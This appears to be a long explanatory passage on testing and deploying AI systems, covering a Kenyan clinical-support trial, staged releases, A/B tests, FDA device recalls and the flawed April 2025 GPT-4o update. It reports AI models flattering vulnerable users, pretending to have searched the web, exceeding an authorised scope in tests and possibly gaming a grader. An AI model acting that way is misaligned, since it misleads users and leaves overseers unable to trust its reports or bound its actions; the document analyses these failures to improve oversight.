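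Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one more.

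The trial confirmed that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. This made little difference to patients, likely in part because most people who visit such a clinic recover within two weeks anyway. Clinicians also often disregarded the tool. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. Unlike in the earlier study, they received no extra incentives to use the tool.

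The earlier study may also have reduced the difference. Its clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared, and the trial began four days after that study ended. Any who joined the group without the tool would have brought what they had learned with them.

One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child whom she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This case shows what the tool can do, but a health service deciding whether to buy it also needs to know how often it leads to correct referrals that staff would otherwise have missed.

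### Staged releases and stopping rules

A pilot with a hundred patients will probably miss a fault that harms one in a thousand. A staged release can find it before the system reaches everyone, provided the team is prepared to stop. Before the first stage, the team writes down who gets access, how long the stage lasts, what it will measure, and which results would stop the release. It also names someone who can stop the release, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on launching on time.

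Other teams could copy the safety oversight that Agweyu and colleagues used in their trial. Researchers reported every death and other serious event to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board reviewed the trial early, after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it.

For the triage tool, one missed heart attack might justify pausing the release while the team finds the cause, while a small rise in complaints might only delay the next stage. The team also needs something to fall back on, such as the previous version or a phone line with enough staff. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear, and two weeks might reveal most missed heart attacks but very few late cancer diagnoses.

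The choice of users matters as much as their number. If the first stage consists of volunteers who like new apps, the team may learn little about patients who struggle with them. The team should include some of these patients early and have extra help available for them.

Comparing one stage with the next can also mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of automated driving. A company that drives more miles will report more crashes even if its cars are no worse, and one that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre will meet harder traffic. Measuring crashes per mile corrects for the extra miles but not for the harder traffic. Similarly, a triage tool that expands in January will be used for more patients with flu, so the team should compare its results with results from the same month at practices that do not yet have the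 tool.

### How many users a stage needs

The formula for clean test runs also gives the size of a stage. A stage needs about 3/*p* users for a 95% chance that at least one failure occurs, where *p* is the failure rate per user.

| Users in the stage | Lowest failure rate with a 95% chance of occurring at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |

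Suppose one in a hundred users of the triage tool has an emergency, and the tool misses one emergency in twenty. It then fails one user in 2,000, and the stage needs about 6,000 users. But if a patient collapses at home and nobody connects this with the tool, the team may record a success. If the team learns of only half the missed emergencies, it needs about 12,000 users, and the tool will miss an emergency in six of them on average. Exposing that many patients to harm is a good reason to look for such failures in scenario tests and silent trials first.

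A team needs even more users to show that a bad outcome has become rarer or more common. Agweyu and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If every patient's result were independent, this would take about 2,300 patients in each group. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so they multiplied this number by 1.5 and also allowed for losing 10% of patients. This gives nearly 8,000 patients in total, and they aimed for 9,000. To detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions, they would have needed more than 100,000.

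Most staged releases of a health tool will therefore be too small to show that it saves lives. They can reveal individual failures and show that large, common harms are unlikely.

### What A/B tests measure and miss

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users version A of a product and others version B, then compares how they behave. The software usually records the results automatically, such as how users rate the answers, how long they stay and whether they come back. Random assignment lets the company separate the effect of the change from the effects of the season or a news story.

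Large services can detect very small differences this way. If about half of users rate an answer as helpful, a test with 100,000 users per version has a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. A/B tests are therefore useful for questions such as whether more patients finish the triage questions when the text is larger.

A/B tests work less well when what the software can record differs from what matters. In Kenya, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An A/B test that counted how many patients stayed with Penda could therefore have favoured a version that encouraged unnecessary antibiotics. In 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests similarly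 favoured a GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew.

Short tests also miss effects that take time. In the Kenyan study, the share of visits with a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks as clinicians learned from the tool. A one-week test would have missed this, and would also miss a gradual loss of skill. People in the two groups may also influence each other. One Kenyan clinician said that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", which would make the tool's benefit look smaller than it was.

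The more measures a team looks at, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so the team should choose its main measure in advance. It should also count rare, serious harms separately, because an average over thousands of satisfied users can hide them.

### Whether a staged release experiments on its users

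A common objection to staged releases is that they use people as test subjects. The first users bear the risk of undiscovered faults, while later users and the company get most of the benefit. Medical researchers need approval and consent to run a test like this, but a software company may release a new version without either. Some rules are looser for small trials, such as the US federal rules that exempt certain pilots from safeguards.

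Defenders of staged release reply that releasing to everyone at once exposes more people to the same unknown faults. This is a good argument for releasing in stages, but only if the system is ready for release. It does not justify skipping a silent trial on the grounds that real users will find the faults anyway. A small stage reduces the number of people harmed, but the harm to each of them can be just as severe, as when the tool misses a patient's heart attack.

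Consent answers the objection better if people know what they are agreeing to. In the first of the two Kenyan studies, the ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form, partly because the study did not change the care that patients would have received during the rollout anyway. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study, and none did, but withdrawing data afterwards is different from declining to have an AI check one's treatment. In the second, a randomised trial, patients gave written consent before the consultation, after hearing that clinicians would have help from AI. This comes closer to meeting the objection, but it takes staff time that the provider of an app with millions of users does not have.

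An app can at least tell people that the tool is new and let them refuse it. Refusal is a real choice only if the alternative is about as good. A patient who must wait 40 minutes on the phone to avoid the triage tool has little choice. Being able to withdraw also protects people only from harms they notice in time, such as rude answers. It doesn't protect someone whom the tool has falsely reassured, because that person has no reason to stop using it.

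Withholding a system can also lead to deaths, even in a silent trial. In the first Kenyan study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. Running silently, the tool had produced several red warnings that the heart and lungs needed closer examination. The researchers judged that the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the group whose clinicians had the tool also died. The tool had produced warnings, but the clinician may not have seen them because it did not yet display them reliably.

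The study was done because nobody yet knew whether the tool's warnings were good enough to act on. But a team running a silent trial can decide beforehand how to handle the most alarming hidden outputs. For example, a senior doctor who is not treating the patients could check those outputs within minutes and call the treating clinician if a patient seems to be in danger. Some outputs would then affect care, making the trial's results slightly harder to interpret, but that is reasonable if the hidden output concerns a possible heart attack.

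## Releases that passed review and then failed

Some AI systems pass all their makers' checks and still fail once people use them. To prevent a repeat, the makers need to know where the review broke down. The examples here, from the triage tool, show the four main possibilities.

| Where the review broke down | Example | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the scenario | Patients paste in old hospital letters, which nobody had considered | The analysis on paper |
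| The team listed the scenario but did not test it | The risk table mentions children, but no test case involves one | The test plan |
| The test gave a false signal | The tool passes on correctly spelled messages, then misses a stroke when a patient misspells "slurred" | The test |
| Someone overruled a true signal | A nurse finds the advice too relaxed, but the average score is good and the launch goes ahead | The decision |

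One release can break down in several places. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 arguably did so in all four.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. Drawing on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the update came about in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers made many versions, and OpenAI ran an A/B test on the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

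OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that such an update goes through. The table adds the results for HH.

| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test messages on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing ("vibe checks") | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
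| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

OpenAI also runs red teaming on its most capable new models and on risky new features, and it checks those models for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. It has not said whether the April update went through red teaming or the checks for severe dangers.

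At OpenAI, a bad result on a safety evaluation could block a launch, but the company used tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was specific enough for OpenAI to test for sycophancy.

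A GPT-4o update had good results, but some testers' impressions were unfavorable. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes the release notes, which mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and some of the answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

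The version that OpenAI restored had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A team that plans to restore an older version should therefore check it for the same fault.

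The Times identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital care. These cases concern ChatGPT in general, and the HH update was in use for less than a week, so they do not measure the harm it did.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown over the previous year. Flattery that does little harm in a reply about a recipe can endanger someone who is deciding whether to stop taking medication. This case comes closest to a use scenario that the review had not listed, although OpenAI already tested some answers about suicide and health.

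OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. But more time for the existing tests would probably not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy.

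The A/B test was misleading because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to score well. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they may have caused the sycophancy.

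A larger A/B test might still have missed the most serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such users, too few to noticeably change an average rating.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the hands-on testers. The criticism is fair but benefits from hindsight. OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and it has not said how often testers had doubts about the updates that turned out well.

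Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 80% of the harmful updates and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 harmful and 27 harmless ones, so only 23% of their objections would be right. If they objected to just 5% of the harmless updates, 64% of their objections would be right. A company that records its testers' objections can work out which figure is closer to the truth.

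Even a 23% chance of harm would have justified a short delay. OpenAI could have tested the old and new versions on a few hundred messages in which users make a false claim or describe an unwise plan, and counted how often each version agreed.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised better tests and delivered some within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports two kinds of sycophancy test. On fixed messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

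These are OpenAI's own figures. Georgetown Law had complained a week earlier that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for anyone to verify them. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned partly to give answers that score well with the grader, as GPT-4o had learned to give answers that users liked.

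OpenAI has since tested at least one small update for sycophancy. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*). In October 2025 it also expanded its standard tests for new models to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

The new mental health test showed how much the earlier ones had missed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Despite that improvement, the August version of GPT-5 did poorly on the new test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. It behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause trouble, so 27% is not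 the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI only partly kept its promise to communicate better. It now announces even small changes in its *Model Release Notes*, such as one in March 2026 that reduced phrases like "You'll never believe…". It had also promised to explain the known limitations of such updates, and the notes do this for a voice update in June 2025 but not for the small updates to its main chat models in 2026. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, an OpenAI research lead wrote in May 2026 that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant improved on sycophancy. The official notes for that update mention style and quality but not sycophancy.

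The most important promise was to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its own staff use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This evaluation comes earlier than the 2025 checks did. It is not clear whether a model that was merely too flattering would fail it, or whether testers' doubts have stopped any launch since 2025.

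OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try them before launch. No such phase appears in the release notes from May 2025 to August 2026, though OpenAI might have run one without announcing it. Users did get the choice of personalities that OpenAI had promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the post that announced the rollback.

### Other releases that went wrong

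Calculator hacking, in which the model only pretended to search the web, appeared with GPT-5.1 and is a clear case of a scenario that the review had not listed. Williams and colleagues forecast that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4. They were wrong, but the forecast came too late to influence that release.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot failed in long conversations. After its release in 2023, it made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. It is unclear how thoroughly Microsoft had tested long conversations before the release. It may have left them out of its list of use scenarios, or listed them but not tested them.

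Bing's trouble with long conversations was an early warning for OpenAI, whose technology it used, and ChatGPT still had a weakness there two years later. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By October, it had built a test set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

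Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger to vulnerable users even earlier. In 2020, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Knowing about a risk does little to protect users unless someone tests for it and the result counts in the decision to release.

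A smaller failure in 2026 came from a change to an existing model's settings. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning in two of its settings, because users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened the time in the Extended setting, which people choose for more thorough reasoning. It restored that setting on 4 February. OpenAI has not said what it checked before the change, but comparing all the settings before and after would have exposed the mistake.

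Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation. A team that reviews only new models would therefore miss some changes that affect users.

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week. It was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in answers flagged for their content, so OpenAI did not have to rely on user complaints to find the problem. OpenAI did not describe the tests it had run beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell where the review failed.

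Releasing a model despite a bad test result can be reasonable. GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of harmful content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the answers on sexual exploitation and judged the violations to be of low severity. For hate speech, OpenAI said only that another of its models scored about the same. This is a weaker argument because that model might also be too permissive. OpenAI released GPT-5 and promised improvements in both areas. It published its results and reasons, so outsiders could dispute the decision, which they could not do with HH until after it had failed.

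### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA's public database of medical device recalls gives evidence of how often reviewed products fail, which single cases cannot show. Recalls include corrections as well as removals from the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the database to 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared.

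Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 were for delays or loss of function. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route, called 510(k). This route does not require makers to test a device on patients.

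The 43.4% partly reflects how new many of the devices were, since any recall of a new device is bound to be an early one. But first recalls were still more common early on after accounting for this. An estimated 96.6% of devices remained free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

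Devices with no reported clinical validation, either on past data or in a trial with new patients, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner. Another possible reason is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

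A second study makes the link with validation look less certain. In June 2026, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled:

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

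The raw difference is again about threefold. But the first study did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, and 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for this and many other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges largely overlap.

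The second study may also have adjusted for too much, because it controlled for problems that users and makers reported after release. If poor validation leads to those problems, and the problems lead to a recall, adjusting for them hides part of the effect. The true link between validation and recalls could therefore be stronger than in the second study and weaker than in the first. Careless makers may both skip validation and build worse products, in which case a clinical study alone would not prevent every recall.

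Only four of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study had published details of the study's design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

The most commonly reported problems with the 43 recalled devices concerned use, including people not using the software as the maker expected. Twelve of the recalled devices had such reports. In total, 31 devices had them, and 39% of those were recalled, compared with 4% of devices without such reports. This supports usability testing, since a study that only compares a device's output with the correct diagnosis would not show that people use it wrongly.

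### Releases that a review stopped

Nearly all this evidence comes from products that reached users. If a review stops a faulty product or gets it repaired, the public usually doesn't hear about it. Public failures alone therefore cannot show how well reviews work. Suppose one company's review stops 90 of 100 faulty versions and another's stops 10 of 20. Both companies release ten faulty versions and look equally careless, although the first review catches 90% and the second 50%.

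The failures that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI learned about HH within days because users could easily screenshot and share a chatbot's flattery, whereas a patient whom a triage tool wrongly reassures has nothing to post. Even direct reports can take time to have an effect. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress.

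A few successes are on record. For example, the silent trial of the kidney model and Anthropic's tests of how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide both led to repairs. It is much harder to find documented cases of a company abandoning a finished product because of a review.

OpenAI also filtered out most of the candidates for the GPT-4o update before the A/B test. It dropped them because others scored higher, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of them was dangerous. One might have been less sycophantic than HH, the version OpenAI released.

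Failures can improve the next review. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use, was tested without its usual safeguards and went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but developers who know about an incident can train against it, so the test is weaker evidence about incidents of other kinds.

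Reviews can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's 2026 system card *GPT-5.5* includes a low score for hateful content. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A company that automatically stopped the release because of the score would have delayed it needlessly, and might have counted the delay as a success for its review.

Developers could make their reviews easier to judge by publishing how many versions each check rejected, why, and how many of those rejections turned out to be false alarms. They could do this without revealing how the models work. OpenAI has disclosed that its new alignment evaluation can block a model, but not how often it has.

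## How the evidence becomes a decision to deploy

When OpenAI decided to launch the GPT-4o update, the test results were good but some testers were uneasy, and no rule allowed their doubts to stop the launch. A team can avoid this situation by deciding before the results arrive which findings would stop the release, who will check the team's reasoning, and who will be accountable for the harm that remains.

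### Blocking criteria

A blocking criterion is a test result or finding that, by prior agreement, stops a release. For a symptom chatbot, a usable criterion would be that even one participant in the validation test missed the advice to call an ambulance because of how the screen presented it. A requirement such as "The chatbot must be safe" is too vague to serve as a blocking criterion.

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, divide the shortcomings of an organisation that wants to adopt an AI system into those that rule out deployment, those that limit it to a pilot, and those that only need watching. Doubt about whether the organisation may legally share the data may rule out deployment. If it can train only a few staff, a pilot may still be possible.

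The researchers base this on two projects in a large public education system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need a referral. The team had an early model within two months, but gaining access to more schools took over six months longer. About a dozen schools have used the system, and wider use depends partly on whether qualified staff can see the children it identifies, which an accuracy test would not have revealed. Two cases cannot show that the sorting predicts which projects will succeed, and the researchers set no general cut-offs.

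Huo and colleagues noted a lack of accepted standards, so any number in a criterion is also partly a guess, even if it is set early.

The team also has to rule out repeating a test until the system happens to pass. Suppose one patient in ten would miss the emergency advice. The chance that all 15 participants in a test notice it is then 21% (0.9^15). If the team runs the test three times without changing the design, the chance of at least one perfect result is 50%. A repeat should therefore count only after a design change, and the team should report every attempt.

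### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have long used them, and the report that English suppliers of health software write under DCB0129 is one. The team states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. For the NHS triage tool, the main claim might be that patients who use it are at least as likely to reach the right service as patients who phone. It would depend on claims like these:

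| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool gives the right advice when it knows the symptoms | Scenario tests |
| It finds out about symptoms that patients leave out | Usability tests and a controlled experiment |
| Patients understand the advice and act on it | Validation test and pilot |
| Patients know what to do when the tool is down | Failure tests |
| The practice can handle the calls during an outage | Rehearsal of the manual fallback |

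All five have to hold. If nobody has tested the second, the main claim is unsupported however good the scenario tests were. A reader can easily miss such a gap in a folder of separate test reports.

People who set out to argue that their product is safe may see only the evidence that supports them. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the preparation of the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. A safety case should therefore include the results that count against its claim, and someone should have the job of looking for flaws in it.

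A safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a triage tool. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to foresee.

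### The reviewer and the person who signs

An independent reviewer is someone who did not build the system. A colleague from another department knows the organisation and can see confidential results, but may have the same boss as the people who want to launch. An outsider can object more freely, but the organisation can more easily withhold information from them. Either reviewer needs the raw results as well as the summary, and their comments should reach the decision-maker unedited. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for clear processes for escalating concerns inside organisations. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

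Before release, a named person has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Suppose 200,000 patients use the triage tool in a year, one in a hundred has an emergency, and the tool wrongly tells 2% of those emergency patients to wait. That is 40 people a year. If receptionists now misdirect 3% of emergency patients, the tool would reduce the number by 20 a year. If they misdirect 1%, it would add 20. The person accepting the risk therefore needs the figure for current practice, which a report on the tool alone does not contain.

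The person who approves deployment should have the power to refuse it and should be accountable for what happens to patients rather than for meeting the launch date. One person is better than a committee for this role, because each committee member can assume that the others have read the file.

They usually have more choices than yes or no:

| Decision | Finding that could justify it for the triage tool |
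|---|---|
| Release | It meets every criterion, and the pilot resembled ordinary use |
| Restrict | It does well with adults and badly with children, and it can reliably ask who is ill |
| Stage | It meets the criteria, but harms rarer than one in a thousand remain untested |
| Delay | It has a serious fault that the team knows how to fix |
| Refuse | Patients do worse with it than on the phone, and redesigns have not helped |

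### A worked example

Suppose a company has three blocking criteria for deploying a symptom chatbot for adults. In the scenario tests, the lower confidence limit must be above 95%. In the validation test, nobody may miss emergency advice because of the design. In the pilot, nobody may come to serious harm.

The chatbot gives the right advice in 1,960 of 2,000 scenario tests, so the lower confidence limit is about 97%. In the validation test, three of 15 participants miss the advice to call an ambulance, because it appears beneath a list of possible causes and they stop reading before they reach it. In a pilot, 500 patients have used the chatbot. None came to serious harm, and most liked it. During the pilot, a nurse read every conversation within the hour and phoned anyone who seemed to be in danger.

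Under a fixed rule, the company delays the launch without having to argue about how much three people in an office should count against 500 satisfied patients. It moves the advice to the top of the screen, repeats the task with 15 new people, and launches if none of them misses the advice.

Under a judgement-based rule, a panel weighs all the evidence together, so the outcome depends on how carefully it looks. A hasty panel sees two good results and one bad one and releases the chatbot without considering how much the pilot could have revealed. A careful panel works out that about five of the 500 patients would have had an emergency. Even if one in five such patients misses the advice, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that none of the five did. The nurse would probably have caught any who did, but the released chatbot will have no nurse, so the pilot tested a safer system than the one the company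 wants to release.

The panel can also estimate how many users would miss the emergency advice after a launch. If the first stage has 10,000 users, about 100 will have an emergency. Three failures out of 15 suggest that about 20 of them would miss the advice, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 48. Moving a paragraph takes a few weeks, so the careful panel also delays the launch.

The panel could reasonably decide otherwise if patients were giving up calling because they couldn't get through. It might then let another 2,000 people use the chatbot while the nurse stays and the designers fix the screen. A simple fixed rule would forbid this. It would also delay the launch needlessly if the three participants had missed the advice only because the test phone's screen was smaller than any the company supports. OpenAI faced a similar choice when GPT-5.5's low score for hateful content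 turned out to come from permitted translations.

The case for the fixed rule is that most panels decide under pressure. By then the company has announced a launch date, and a clever team can nearly always explain away one bad result. Outsiders can also check whether a company followed a fixed rule, which is much harder with a judgement. Fixed criteria therefore suit the few failures that could kill someone, and panels can use judgement for the rest. An exception to a fixed criterion should require written reasons and the signature of someone with no stake in the launch date.

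### The US federal rules

The rules for US federal agencies combine fixed duties with exceptions of this kind. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, set them out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding on benefits and identifying criminal suspects. An agency can decide that a particular use in these categories is not high-impact, but an official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

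Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency has to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the supplier won't share the model or its data, the agency can query the service and observe the answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back.

The agency also has to write an impact assessment. It covers the intended purpose, the expected benefit compared with the current process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in development looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the person who accepts the risk, who then signs the assessment. OMB wants that person to be at the lowest appropriate level and suggests someone accountable for what the system is meant to achieve.

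Other duties cover monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and user feedback. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

These duties have two exceptions, waivers and pilots. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and normally must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt in and out of a pilot where possible, and the agency must still apply the usual practices where practicable.

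This list is reasonable, and the signature makes it hard for an agency to deploy a risky system without anyone having decided to. But OMB sets no pass mark for the tests, and the reviewer can comment on a deployment but not stop it. Watching people use the system is only one of several suggested ways to collect feedback, so an agency could comply fully without finding out whether people can use it. OMB also sets no limit on the size or length of a pilot, so an agency could use the exemption either to test a system cautiously or to avoid the requirements.

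### The record in April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and some did not reply. The table draws on the replies and on the agencies' public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What happened |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
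| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at one laboratory, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails; its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
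| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The best evidence that the deadline had an effect comes from Veterans Affairs, where four systems lost their deployed status. The inventory does not show whether those four failed a test or merely lacked paperwork, and a completed entry for any of the other 90 does not show that its tests were good.

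The reclassifications are harder to judge. A general office assistant may well not be the principal basis for any important decision, in which case the Energy Department was right. But reclassifying a system takes far less work than testing it, so an agency short of time has a reason to prefer it.

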